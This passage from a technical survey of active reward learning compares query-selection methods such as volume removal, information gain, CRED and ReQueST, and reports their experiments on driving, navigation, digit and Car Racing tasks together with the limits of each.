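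Bıyık and colleagues argue that the 2017 experiments worked so well because the optimiser usually stopped at one of the problem's many local optima instead of finding the global optimum, which is a useless question. If so, an optimiser that found the global optimum more often would have produced worse questions.

There may be another reason. To speed up sampling, Sadigh and colleagues replaced the choice probability with a simpler function, which is min(1, exp(w · φ)) for answer A. When the two trajectories are identical, φ is zero, so the function equals 1 for every candidate and the answer rules none of them out. If their optimiser also used this function to score questions, an identical pair had the lowest possible score.

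In either case, the dynamics did not cause the problem. A perfect dynamics model guarantees that a car could drive both trajectories, but it doesn't affect whether comparing them is useful.

### Information gain

Exact duplicates are the extreme case of a more common fault, asking people to compare trajectories that are too similar to tell apart. Bıyık and colleagues describe a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, between 0 and 10 metres per second. To halve the range, it asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A correct answer would rule out half the possibilities, but nobody can see the difference. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) likewise warns that volume removal performs poorly when many trajectories are similar.

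Their remedy is to maximise the information that the answer is expected to give about w. This can be written as a difference between two uncertainties:

I = H(answer) − E_w[ H(answer, given w) ]

Here H is entropy, which for a two-way choice is 1 bit at 50:50 and 0 when the answer is certain. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will choose. The second is how unsure the person would be, averaged over the candidate rewards.

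For the overtaking question in the table, the robot's uncertainty is 1 bit. A person with either set of values would be 95% sure, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.29 bits, so the gain is 0.71 bits. For the identical pair, both uncertainties are 1 bit and the gain is zero, the lowest possible value. Ensemble disagreement also scores an identical pair as zero, because every network in the ensemble predicts 50%.

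Information gain requires no separate term for easiness and takes about as much computation as volume removal. It also provides a rule for when to stop. The value of a question is its information gain minus a penalty, such as the time it takes to answer. The robot should stop asking once the best available question has a negative value, because the gains diminish and later questions can't make up the loss.

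A simpler repair is to let people answer "about equal". Bıyık and colleagues found that this improved volume removal, since an identical pair no longer has the top score, though its score is still close to the maximum. With the setting they used, the model predicts "about equal" for 46% of identical pairs and each of the other two answers for 27%, so the expected volume removed is 0.64, against an upper limit of 0.67. This may be why learning was still faster with information gain than with volume removal when people had the extra option.

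They compared the two scores in simulation on an abstract linear system, the driving task, a robot that tosses objects into baskets and a robot arm that reaches past obstacles. In each environment they generated 500,000 random questions and chose the best one by each score, which avoids the local optima that may have kept volume removal from doing worse. Information gain learned the weights of 100 simulated users faster in all four environments. It also led to clearly fewer wrong answers than volume removal, especially early on, and slightly fewer than random questions.

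Tests with real users gave the same result. Fifteen people took part in the driving and tossing simulations and 12 worked with a physical Fetch robot arm. Each answered 30 questions, 15 from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had produced each question.

- People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005).
- Volume removal more often produced pairs that people couldn't tell apart. The difference was significant for driving (p < 0.05) and for tossing (p < 0.005).
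- In driving and tossing, people preferred the final behaviour learned through information gain (p < 0.05). Bıyık and colleagues did not ask this about the Fetch robot, for which optimising a final trajectory was too expensive.

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports the same pattern, but it uses the same tasks and 30-question design, so it adds little independent support.

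Information gain still weights all information about w equally, including information that would not change how the car drives. It also relies on the choice model to predict which comparisons people will find easy, a limitation that Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge.

### Optimising the environment as well

An acquisition function can only choose among the trajectories that an environment allows. If every route to a customer runs over asphalt, comparing routes won't show how much the person dislikes asphalt. Sadigh and colleagues had already let their optimiser set the starting state and the other car's behaviour. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) extends this to the layout and physical conditions of the scene.

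CRED keeps the linear reward, the distribution over weights and the information-gain score, but it runs two nested searches instead of following the gradient of that score. Tung and colleagues argue that optimising pairs of trajectories directly too often ends in poor local optima.

1. An outer search proposes an environment, for example by changing which streets are grass and which are gravel.
2. The algorithm samples many weight vectors from the current distribution and keeps a few that point in very different directions.
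3. For each of these it computes the trajectory that would be best if those were the true weights.
4. It calculates the information gain for every pair of these trajectories and keeps the best pair.
5. The outer search uses that score to choose the next environment to try. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and favours environments where the predicted score is high or very uncertain.

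Steps 2 and 3 closely resemble the weaker baseline of 2017, which also optimised trajectories for sampled weights. Unlike the baseline, CRED selects which pair of trajectories to show the person. Each trajectory is sensible behaviour for somebody, and plausible people would disagree about which of the two is better.

Tung and colleagues tested CRED in three simulated domains, with 10 simulated users in each. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft has to land and the environment search sets the wind. In the tabletop task, a robot arm carries coffee over a table and the search moves the objects, including a laptop and a phone. In the navigation task, a delivery robot crosses a real street network and the search changes the surfaces. They measured the correlation between true and learned rewards over a grid of feature values.

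CRED's final correlations were 0.998, 0.979 and 0.906. It passed 0.95 within 4 questions in Lunar Lander and 10 on the tabletop, but took around 16 to reach its lower final correlation in navigation. CRED beat the method of Bıyık and colleagues, which chooses among random rollouts by information gain. It also beat a method modelled on that of Christiano and colleagues, which follows the best policy for the average weights with some random exploration. That method levelled off at around 0.6 and stopped producing informative questions after about eight. Removing either the environment search or the sampled weights made CRED slower or less accurate.

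Twenty-five people then answered six questions per task with each of three methods. For this study, Tung and colleagues gave the random rollouts an advantage by drawing them from randomly varied environments. The table shows medians.

| Measure | CRED | Random rollouts in random environments | Policy for average weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward correlation, tabletop | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Reward correlation, navigation | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
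| Ease of choosing (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

CRED's lead over the random rollouts in tabletop accuracy was not statistically significant. The participants also followed instructions about what to prefer, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics, so the true reward was a weighted sum of the same features that the reward model used. The study therefore could not reveal an error caused by a missing feature. The method also takes substantial computation, since it must optimise a new set of trajectories for every environment it considers.

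The random rollouts did much better with simulated users. In navigation, they were the only alternative with randomised environments that CRED did not beat, apparently because their paths did not have to reach the goal and so covered a wider range of features. The features of an aimless path are readily available to a simulated user, but people found such paths hard to interpret. The algorithm still selected them by information gain because its choice model does not account for how hard a trajectory is to interpret.

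## Two-dimensional navigation: finding false positives before deployment

The driving algorithms could adjust only a few weights on features that a programmer had chosen. A neural reward model isn't limited to such features, so it can represent more of what a person wants, but it can also be wrong in places that nobody thought to check. ReQueST, which Reddy and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2020, searches for those places. In their simplest control task, a point moves around a square map containing a goal and a trap.

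### The reward ensemble and the algorithm

The reward model in ReQueST is an ensemble of m networks. For each transition, network i outputs a probability pᵢ(c) for each class c, which is good, unsafe or neutral. Averaging over the networks gives p̄(c), and the predicted reward weights each class's fixed value R_c by that average:

R̂(s, a, s′) = Σ_c p̄(c) · R_c, where p̄(c) = (1/m) Σᵢ pᵢ(c)

For navigation, Reddy and colleagues used four networks and the class values given earlier (1, −10 and 0). With these values, the predicted reward is positive only if "good" is more than ten times as probable as "unsafe".

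Predicting classes also caps the predicted reward at 1 per transition. A network that outputs the reward directly can predict 500 for an input unlike its training data, and that one state could then outweigh a long stretch of good ones. False positives are still possible with classes, because the networks can assign 99.9% probability to an unfamiliar state being good.

To synthesise a query, the optimiser looks for the trajectory τ that maximises

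J(τ) + λ · log p(τ), where log p(τ) = log p(s₀) + Σₜ log p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

J is the acquisition function and the second term is the realism penalty. The first part of the penalty comes from a generative model of initial states and measures how typical s₀ is. The rest comes from the dynamics model. If that model predicts a Gaussian with fixed variance around the expected next state, each of its terms is a constant minus a multiple of the squared distance between the chosen and expected states, so these terms are the collocation penalty described earlier.

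The algorithm follows the loop described earlier, from labelled demonstrations to a deployed planning agent. For each of the four acquisition functions, it finds the trajectory that maximises the expression above, and the user labels every transition in that trajectory. It then trains the networks on the enlarged dataset by maximum likelihood, adjusting their weights to make the user's labels as probable as possible.

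### Four kinds of query

The acquisition functions differ in the kind of mistake they are likely to find. In the table, D is the set of trajectories already in the dataset and d is a distance between two trajectories.

| Query | Acquisition function J(τ) | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise uncertainty | Mean over transitions of (1/m) Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄) | Transitions on which the networks disagree |
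| Maximise reward | Σ R̂(s, a, s′) | False positives |
| Minimise reward | −Σ R̂(s, a, s′) | Unsafe states, and good states that the model scores as bad |
| Maximise novelty | −(mean over τ′ in D of exp(−d(τ, τ′))) | Behaviour unlike anything in the dataset |

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution, p, is from another, q. It is the sum of p(c) · ln(p(c)/q(c)) over the classes c, and its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

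Take an ensemble of two networks, and suppose that a transition can only be good or neutral. The first network predicts (0.9, 0.1), meaning 90% good and 10% neutral, and the second predicts (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.5, 0.5). Each network's divergence from the average is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

so the ensemble disagrees by about 0.37 nats. In another ensemble, both networks predict (0.5, 0.5). Each one matches the average exactly, every logarithm is ln 1 = 0, and the disagreement is 0.

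Both ensembles predict the same average reward, 0.5, but only the first case calls for a label. There, one network predicts "good" and the other predicts "neutral", so either answer contradicts one of them, and retraining on it will change the ensemble. In the second case, both networks already predict that the user will say "good" half the time. That would be the right prediction for a spot on the very edge of the goal, where the user's answers vary, and another label there would add almost no information.

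This is the information gain of the previous section in a different form, with the networks in place of the sampled weight vectors and the classes in place of the two possible choices. The entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats, the same number.

However, the networks can agree completely and still have something to learn, because they trained on the same labels and may extrapolate from them in the same way. The next table gives invented predictions for four places on a map, again with only the good and neutral classes.

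| Place | P(good), network 1 | P(good), network 2 | Disagreement (nats) | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the start, labelled neutral | 2% | 2% | 0 | 0.02 |
| Edge of the goal | 90% | 10% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Inside the goal, labelled good | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0.95 |
| Beyond the goal, no labels | 99% | 99% | 0 | 0.99 |

Maximising uncertainty produces a query at the edge of the goal, which helps to locate the boundary. It misses the last row, where both networks confidently make the same mistake. Maximising reward produces a query there. The drawback of always checking the highest predicted rewards is that a query is nearly wasted when the user confirms the prediction, as would happen if the last row were in fact part of the goal.

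Minimising the predicted reward, by contrast, helps the reward model learn which states are unsafe. The penalty for those states can deter the agent only if the model identifies them, which requires labelled examples. Once the ensemble can roughly predict where the unsafe states are, these queries collect more examples of them and also reveal safe states that it wrongly predicts to be unsafe.

Novelty does not use the reward model. Suppose every labelled transition is near the corner (0, 0) and d is the straight-line distance. A query in that corner scores −1, because exp(0) = 1. A query at the opposite corner (1, 1) is 1.41 away and scores −0.24. The optimiser therefore moves queries towards the far corner even if every network predicts that nothing of interest is there.

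### The map, the trap and the simulated user

In the navigation task, the agent has to reach a circular goal region and avoid a circular trap, without initially knowing where either is. The goal is towards the lower left of the map and the trap towards the upper right. The agent starts at (0, 0), in the lower left corner, during training. In the test it starts at (1, 1), in the upper right, with the trap between it and the goal. Leike and Reddy describe this shift in starting position as intentional.

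The agent also moves less than 0.01 per step, so even a straight run between opposite corners takes more than 141 steps. Real trajectories from the training environment therefore mostly cover the lower left of the map unless something drives the agent out of it.

The simulated user is a program that is given the locations of the two regions and makes no mistakes. The released code, *ReQueST* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019), uses this kind of simulated user in all of its experiments.

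Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two methods adapted from earlier work. Both label real trajectories from the training environment. One collects random trajectories, and the other collects those of an agent that maximises the current predicted reward, much as Christiano and colleagues did. They ran the experiment three times with different random seeds.

### The first queries beyond the goal

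The initial demonstrations contain neutral labels on the way to the goal and good labels once the agent has arrived, but no labels beyond the goal. A network can fit this data with the simple rule that reward increases with distance travelled, much as the reward model did in the earlier example of an agent on a line.

In the navigation task, the first reward-maximising queries landed beyond the goal, where the reward model had extrapolated from the good labels. The simulated user labelled these queries neutral, so they were false positives. The labels corrected the reward model's errors before any agent had acted on them.

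In deployment, an agent that starts in the upper right would have little reason to go to the goal if its reward model mistakenly predicted high reward everywhere beyond the goal. According to Leike and Reddy, the reward models trained on labelled real trajectories made this mistake, extrapolating the goal region incorrectly and learning nothing about the trap. In the published maps of predicted reward, ReQueST's model has a clear region of low reward in the upper right, and the baseline's has none.

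A reward model that scores the trap as neutral makes a different kind of error, at least for single states, because it fails to penalize the trap but doesn't reward it. However, a path that cuts through the trap and ends in the goal still gets a high total from this model. The user would reject that path, so it is a false positive even though no single state on it needs to be one.

### Detection, crashes and arrivals

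ReQueST's reward model detected 100% of the unsafe states without any agent having to enter the trap. The baselines had a failure rate of 75%. In the learning curves that Leike and Reddy published, the crash rate with ReQueST fell from about 90% to almost nothing as the number of queries grew, while the baselines stayed somewhere between 70% and 90%. More labels did not help the baselines because the labels came from the wrong part of the map.

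The success rate shows that the reward model did not reach a detection rate of 100% simply by calling every state unsafe. If it had, the agent could not have reached the goal, but with ReQueST it did so in roughly 60% to 80% of the test episodes, against none for the baselines. The figures also imply that in a fair number of episodes the agent neither crashed nor reached the goal, so the reward model or the planner evidently still had faults that the crash rate doesn't show.

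The difference between almost no crashes and 70% or more is too large to attribute to chance, but three seeds give little information about how much ReQueST's success rate would vary between training runs.

### Queries that needed no dynamics

Every query in the navigation task was a single transition, so the optimiser never had to pass a gradient back through a series of steps. The result therefore doesn't show how the method handles the long products of derivatives that vanish or explode over 50 steps.

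The dynamics were hard-coded as well. Reddy and colleagues used a formula for the point's movement, with some Gaussian noise, instead of the usual learned network. This formula was very unlikely to cause planning errors at deployment, and it had no flaws for the optimiser to exploit during query synthesis.

The dynamics model had no influence on the queries, because setting λ = 0 removes the realism penalty from the objective and leaves only J(τ). The optimiser can then choose the first state, the action and the next state independently of one another. It can even choose a jump across the whole map in one step, whereas the real agent covers less than a hundredth of the map's width. On this task, Reddy and colleagues tried only the two extremes, λ = 0 and λ = ∞, in what they call a "sanity check".

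The task reduces to searching a square for informative points. This is a fair test of the acquisition functions and of the idea that a user can label places the agent has not visited. But it does not test the main worry with learned dynamics, which is that the optimiser will produce impossible states, because every point on the map is a possible state.

The search is also easy. An 11 by 11 grid puts a label every 0.1 across the map, and its 121 labels would be enough to find both regions, provided that neither is much smaller than the spacing. An equally fine grid over a state of 32 numbers would need about 2 × 10³³ labels. Much of ReQueST's advantage over the baselines in navigation comes from the fact that it can query the upper right of the map at all. Because the baselines have to start from (0, 0), comparing ReQueST with them can't separate the benefit of this freedom from how well the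 acquisition functions use it.

### Leaving out the reward-maximising queries

Reddy and colleagues also ran ReQueST with some kinds of query left out. Dropping only the reward-maximising queries did not hurt performance in the navigation task, which is some evidence against the idea that these queries are what protect an agent from false positives.

The other three kinds of query can probably work on a map this small. Novelty queries spread over the whole square, so they will eventually land beyond the goal and get the same neutral label. After one such label, the networks' predictions of how far the goal extends are likely to differ, and the uncertainty-maximising queries can locate its edge. The reward-maximising queries become less useful as the model improves, because once the highest predicted reward is inside the goal, the user's labels only confirm what the model already predicts.

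None of this would carry over easily to a problem with many dimensions. There, queries chosen for novelty can keep producing unfamiliar states for as long as anyone is willing to label them, and most of those states have no bearing on what the agent will do. Reward-maximising queries should be more useful there, but the navigation data can't show whether they are. Leike and Reddy conclude only that the usefulness of each kind of query depends on the domain and on the amount of data already collected.

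The shift in starting position matters at least as much. Without it, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes did worse, presumably because labels in the upper right don't help an agent that stays beside the goal.

### A reimplementation on rearranging objects

*Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues, 2022) later used ReQueST as a baseline on tasks with a harder reward to learn. In these tasks, an agent watches one demonstration of someone rearranging objects and then has to reach the same goal in a new layout.

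One demonstration fits many goals. Suppose it ends with a triangle between a circle and a square. The goal may have been to put the triangle between the two, close to both, or close to the square regardless of the circle. All of these goals fit the demonstration, but they lead to different arrangements in other situations. A reward model that has learned the wrong goal will give a high score to an arrangement that the person rejects.

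Their own method, GEM, short for Graph-based Equivalence Mappings, treats the reward as an average of terms for pairs of objects. A graph records which pairs count. GEM also considers whether a relation survives rotating one object around the other, or changing the distance between them. In each round it proposes a change, for example that the pair of circle and square doesn't matter, and retrains the reward model under that assumption. It then looks for an arrangement s that maximises

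R_new(s) − 0.2 · R_old(s)

and asks whether this arrangement would be acceptable. In the example, it might move the square far away and leave the triangle beside the circle. If the answer is no, GEM discards the proposal and keeps the old reward model. The query is an attempt to find a false positive of the new model before adopting it.

Netanyahu and colleagues tested both methods on eight tasks in a two-dimensional physics simulation. A program answered the queries, and they ran each method with three seeds. To score a learned reward model, they took the arrangement in the new layout that it rated highest, after subtracting a small penalty for moving objects, and checked whether it met the true goal. ReQueST failed to learn a reward that generalised on any of the eight tasks. GEM improved greatly on the reward learned from the demonstration alone. On a ninth task, three people answered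 30 queries for each method, and GEM again did significantly better.

The ReQueST in this comparison was not quite the one from 2019. Netanyahu and colleagues made several changes, most of them for the sake of a fair comparison:

- They trained the ensemble on the expert demonstration first, as they did with GEM.
- They replaced the reward networks with a graph-based architecture similar to their own.
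- They kept only two classes, good and neutral, since the tasks contained nothing unsafe.
- They used the true physics simulator in place of a learned dynamics model.
- They limited each query to a single state, as in the navigation task, and sampled it relative to the previous query, starting from the end of the demonstration.

The ensemble again had four networks. The first four changes should have helped ReQueST or made little difference. The last one is more doubtful, because actions in this simulation are discrete, with 11 possible moves per object, and the sampling procedure comes from GEM. So the reimplementation apparently tested ReQueST's acquisition functions without its gradient-based search.

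GEM was also trained far more than the ReQueST ensemble. It made 5,000 network updates per query, while the ensemble made 1,000 updates on the demonstration and then 10 for every four queries. Over 30 queries, that comes to 150,000 updates for GEM and about 75 for the ensemble after the demonstration. Extra training on so few labels might just have overfitted them, but the gap is so wide that it is hard to tell how much of the failure was due to ReQueST's queries. The tasks also suited GEM, because its designers built them from the kind of pairwise relations that its graph represents.

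Even so, the failure is plausible. In the navigation task, each label applies to a place, and nearby places mostly deserve the same label. But a "yes" or "no" to an arrangement of three or four objects doesn't identify which relations were needed or which one was wrong. GEM learns more from each answer because it changes its assumption about one relation at a time and can turn one labelled arrangement into many equivalent ones. The GEM variant that asked random questions also failed on all the tasks.

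Netanyahu and colleagues also tested reward-maximising queries by removing the second term from GEM's objective, so that the query maximised only the new model's reward. This variant succeeded on some of the eight tasks, but no longer on all of them. An arrangement that the new model scores highly may also score highly under the old model, and the user's approval then gives no reason to prefer either model. Subtracting the old model's score pushes the query towards arrangements that the new model scores higher than the old one does, where a "no" from the user would show that the new model is wrong.

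## Handwritten digits and car racing: realistic against informative queries

A query on the navigation map is a position, so it always makes sense to the user. With images, an optimiser that searches for informative queries can easily produce one that nobody can label. Researchers ran into this problem 27 years before ReQueST.

### Blurs between a 5 and a 7

Baum and Lang, in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, trained small neural networks by query synthesis. Their algorithm starts with one positive and one negative example. The correct label changes somewhere on the straight line between them, so the algorithm queries the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats. Ten queries locate the point where the label changes to about a thousandth of the line's length. With *n* inputs, *n* such points determine the weights of one hidden unit.

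Query learning worked very well when another network supplied the answers. For a target network with 100 inputs and 50 hidden units, it reached 99% accuracy in 1.5 hours, while ordinary training was stuck at 90% accuracy on the training data after 150 hours.

In 1992 Lang and Baum tried the method on handwritten digits, with people answering the queries. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, report that a typical query was a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and that people's answers were too inconsistent for the attempt to succeed. Bisection copes badly with such answers because after one wrong answer it discards the half that contains the boundary and searches only the other half.

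Better drawing would not entirely solve this, because the most informative queries lie near the boundary, where people are also least sure. Angluin and colleagues suggest letting people answer "I don't know" and letting the final classifier give such a blur either label. That is reasonable if the classifier will only be used on real handwriting, but it is riskier for a reward model. The agent plans in a dynamics model that can also produce blurs, and the planner could choose trajectories that lead to a blur if its predicted reward is high.

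Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, explains that researchers proposed choosing queries from real data to avoid unrecognisable ones. He also describes a laboratory robot that successfully used synthesised queries to design its own experiments on yeast mutants. The label was whether the yeast grew, so nobody had to recognise a query. The materials cost a hundredth as much as they would have for random experiments.

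Better generative models later made it more practical for people to label synthesized examples. *Generative Adversarial Active Learning* (Zhu and Bento, 2017) used a network that turns a short code into an image, and adjusted the code along the gradient until the image was close to the classifier's decision boundary. People could label the resulting 5s and 7s, but they could not confidently identify most of the generated cats and dogs, so the experiment used cars and horses instead.

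Mayer and Timofte (2018), in *Adversarial Sampling for Active Learning*, report that this method did worse than labelling random real images, partly because some synthetic images were hard to label. Their own method also generates an image, but people then label the most similar real image from a pool. On a task of telling two digits apart, it reached 98.5% accuracy with 200 labels, while random selection needed 500 to do the same. This change would not work for ReQueST, because the recording most similar to an imagined crash may well be an uneventful drive.

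Another option is to change the question people are asked. Huijser and van Gemert (2017), in *Active Decision Boundary Annotation with Deep Generative Models*, generate a row of images along a line and have a person mark where the class changes. They found people could do this effectively. Reddy and colleagues cite this work as inspiration, but ReQueST collects ordinary labels.

### The realism penalty

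ReQueST's objective is J + λ log p, where J is the acquisition function and p is the trajectory's probability under the learned models. The second term is meant to keep queries readable, and its weight λ sets the trade-off between realism and information. With λ = 0.1, a trajectory whose log p is 10 lower must score at least 1 higher on J to be worth choosing.

As λ grows, the gaps between the chosen states and those the dynamics model predicts shrink towards zero, so Reddy and colleagues write λ = ∞ for shooting. The notation is a little loose, because a literal limit would also force the first state to be the most probable one, while shooting leaves it free.

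Optimising compressed codes instead of pixels also helps keep queries realistic. The encoder and decoder form a variational autoencoder, and training pushes its codes towards a standard normal distribution. A code drawn at random from that distribution therefore usually decodes to a plausible image. Even at λ = 0, a query can only contain images that the decoder can produce.

### Labelling digits that training left out

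The digit experiment isolates the choice of queries, because classifying a digit involves no sequence of actions. The state is an image from the standard MNIST collection of handwritten digits, and the action is naming the digit. The training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9, and the test environment only 0 to 4. The autoencoder compressed each image from 784 pixels to 8 numbers. Reddy and colleagues used only the uncertainty and novelty queries, because maximising or minimising predicted reward is not useful in a one-step classification task.

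ReQueST did much better than labelling images from the training environment. This is expected, because those images never included the digits 0 to 4. An intermediate λ gave the best accuracy.

At λ = 0.1, the value used for uncertainty queries, the penalty keeps the best query from being very unusual. Four networks can disagree by at most ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. If log p is minus the squared length of the code, plus a constant, then a code with a squared length above 13.9 loses more to the penalty than it could gain from disagreement. About 92% of random codes fall within that limit.

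Reddy and colleagues used λ = 0.01 for novelty queries, whose scores range from −1 to 0. The same reasoning gives a limit of 100, which excludes almost nothing. This may be why the uncertainty queries looked ambiguous but coherent, while the novelty queries looked grainy.

A very large λ would move all the codes towards the origin, so the queries would look alike. An intermediate value is likely to be best when the useful images are unusual but still recognisable.

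The pictures decoded from the novelty queries also often showed the same few digits, even though the queries' codes were far from those of the labelled images. Distance between codes is evidently a poor measure of what a person would find new. Leaving these queries out hurt performance at first but helped once enough labels had accumulated.

The task was easier than it sounds, partly because the autoencoder had trained on all ten digits and could already draw those missing from the training environment. For a robot, this would be like having footage of the dangerous situations and lacking only the labels. The experiment does not show that ReQueST can produce a kind of image that was absent from its generative model's training data.

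The labels also came from a program, a k-nearest-neighbours classifier that labels an image according to the most similar images in the full set of labelled data. It assigns a definite label to any image, however blurred, and the same label every time, so the inconsistent labelling that made Lang and Baum's approach fail could not occur.

Simulated labels can be good enough to replace human labels, but this needs checking. Zarecki and Markovitch (2018), in *Textual Membership Queries*, synthesised sentences for five classification tasks and used a trained classifier in place of a human labeller. They then had people label 100 synthesised sentences per task, and the classifier's accuracy on these was within 2% of its accuracy on real sentences. However, their algorithm changes a real sentence one word at a time and keeps its grammar intact, so its queries should be much easier to read than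 an optimised image.

### Fifty imagined steps of driving

Car Racing is a video game in which a car follows a winding track. Of the three domains, only this one required ReQueST to synthesise long trajectories with learned dynamics. Each state is a top-down colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, and each action sets the steering, gas and brake. A simulated user labelled a transition good if the car drove onto a new patch of road, unsafe if it left the road, and neutral if it was on a patch it had already visited. Training and test used the same starting conditions.

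The dynamics model works on the autoencoder's codes. A recurrent network carries information from step to step in a memory of 256 numbers, and a mixture density network then predicts five possible next codes and a probability for each. Several predictions are useful because the next frame can be uncertain, for example when the road about to come into view could bend either way.

At first, the optimiser chose the codes of all the frames, limited only by the penalty. The queries were incomprehensible even when λ was high, so Reddy and colleagues made two changes.

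The first was to start each query from a real recorded state instead of an optimised one. This guarantees that the opening frame is possible, even if the generative model is flawed.

The second was to stop choosing the next code directly. The optimiser instead chooses five mixture coefficients, *m*, and the next code is the average of the five predictions weighted by *m*. It can therefore only blend outcomes that the dynamics model already predicts. A penalty discourages it from favouring the improbable ones. If ψ denotes the probabilities that the model assigns to the five predictions, the penalty at each step is λ times the cross-entropy

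H(m, ψ) = −Σₖ mₖ ln ψₖ

Suppose there are two predictions, a left bend with probability 0.9 and a right bend with probability 0.1. Putting all the weight on the left bend gives a cross-entropy of 0.11, and putting it all on the right bend gives 2.30. The right bend is therefore worth choosing only if its acquisition value is at least 2.19λ higher. Using the model's own probabilities as coefficients gives 0.33, so the penalty is slightly lower for the single most probable outcome than for the average.

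Without the penalty, the optimiser can pick whichever outcome best serves its objective at every step. If it picked a one-in-five outcome 50 times in a row, each step would look possible, but the whole sequence would have a probability of about 10⁻³⁵. A person watching the video might not realise that the car's behaviour depended on extreme luck.

Reddy and colleagues found that λ = ∞ worked best in Car Racing and used it for all four kinds of query. Shooting takes each next state from the dynamics model, so it apparently leaves no coefficients to optimise. The second change would then have mattered only in the runs with a smaller λ.

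The project page by Reddy, Dragan and colleagues shows how the setting affects individual queries. With realistic settings, the reward-maximising query shows the car driving down the road and taking a turn, and the reward-minimising query shows it leaving the road as fast as possible. In the query that maximises uncertainty, the car drives to the edge of the road and slows down. In the query that maximises novelty, it stays still, because the training data mostly show it moving.

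With informative settings, most of these behaviours stay the same but look less realistic. The novelty query changes completely, and the car now drives towards the white void beyond the edge of the map. Labelling this behaviour is unlikely to help teach a car to drive.

### Better than random imagination

ReQueST produced better driving than either of the baselines that labelled real trajectories. Those trajectories lacked variety and rarely left the road, so reward models trained on them couldn't reliably distinguish good, unsafe and neutral transitions. The agent trained with ReQueST also drove faster and covered more new road than the cautious demonstrations that provided its first labels.

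Some of this advantage could come merely from using imagined trajectories. Reddy and colleagues therefore tested another baseline that used the same generative model without an optimiser. It sampled random codes for digits, random positions for navigation, and random actions in the learned dynamics model for Car Racing. Unlike comparisons with the earlier baselines, this one isolates the contribution of the acquisition functions.

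The table summarises the comparison along with the λ and omission experiments, each of which used three random seeds.

| Domain | Length of a query | Best λ | ReQueST against random imagined queries | Omission that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | One image | Intermediate | Learned faster | Uncertainty; novelty at first |
| Navigation | One transition | 0 (of 0 and ∞) | Learned faster | Uncertainty |
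| Car Racing | 50 transitions | ∞ | Clearly better driving | Reward-minimising hurt most |

In the two small domains, random queries eventually reach most of the relevant states, so optimisation mainly reduces the number of labels needed. Optimisation matters most in Car Racing, because fifty random actions rarely produce anything that looks like deliberate driving, let alone a fast run off the road.

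Omitting the reward-minimising queries hurt most in Car Racing because they supplied examples of leaving the road, which were otherwise rare. The class values probably made these examples more important. Reddy and colleagues wanted to avoid an overly cautious driver, so they set good at 10 and unsafe at only −1, the reverse of the emphasis in navigation. With these values, a transition that the ensemble rates 10% good and 90% unsafe still gets a predicted reward of +0.1. If good is the only alternative, the ensemble must rate leaving the road as more than 90% likely to be unsafe before it predicts a penalty.

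A reward model trained on too few unsafe examples can thus have false positives all along the roadside. Reward-minimising queries can remove them if the model already gives some roadside states a low score. Reward-maximising queries instead target stretches of grass that the model confidently scores as good.

The Car Racing experiments provide no direct evidence of how well those queries find such errors. Reddy and colleagues measured the false positive rate only in navigation, and for Car Racing they reported the agent's true reward. Better driving suggests a better reward model, but it doesn't show which errors the labels corrected.

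### Likely under the model, impossible on the road

The realism penalty would rule out impossible trajectories if p were the true probability of a trajectory. But p is learned and measures only how well a trajectory agrees with the generative model. Where that model is wrong, the penalty can favour an impossible trajectory over a real one.

For example, a robot at position 0.9 might try to move forward by 0.3 and hit a wall at position 1, where it stops. The dynamics model learned from recordings that contain no collisions, so it predicts a position of 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A query in which the robot passes through the wall to 1.2 matches this prediction exactly and gets the best possible score for realism. A query in which the robot stops at the wall is four standard deviations off, which lowers log p by 4²/2 = 8. The model therefore rates the impossible step as about 3,000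 times as probable as the real one.

Setting λ = ∞ doesn't help, because it closes the gaps that collocation can leave but doesn't correct errors in the predictions.

There is also no term in p for how likely anyone is to take the actions, so an optimiser can choose a sequence of steering commands unlike any in the recordings without being directly penalised. Denoising penalties, discussed later in connection with planning, can cover actions as well as states.

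Testing the dynamics model on held-out recordings may not reveal the problem, because they lack the same situations as the training recordings. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that a good model can be difficult to learn from existing recordings in complex visual environments. They suggest collecting more data with the agent as it learns. This would test the predictions where the agent goes, but it would also bring back some of the real-world risk that imagined queries are meant to avoid.

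## Apple collection in three dimensions with human labellers

A program supplied the labels in all three of the original ReQueST experiments, so they could not show whether people can judge imagined behaviour. Rahtz and colleagues had contractors record the trajectories used to train the dynamics model and rate the imagined trajectories. They also used a harder setting, a three-dimensional arena that the agent sees from a first-person view.

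### The arena and its two hazards

Two apples lie in the open and a third is behind a gate, which opens when the agent steps on a button. The agent can move forwards and backwards and turn left and right, and it eats an apple by moving close to it. An episode ends when the agent eats the apple behind the gate or after 900 steps, about 15 seconds. The colours, the positions of the two open apples and the agent's starting position vary between episodes.

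In the cliff-edge version the arena has no walls, and falling off ends the episode.

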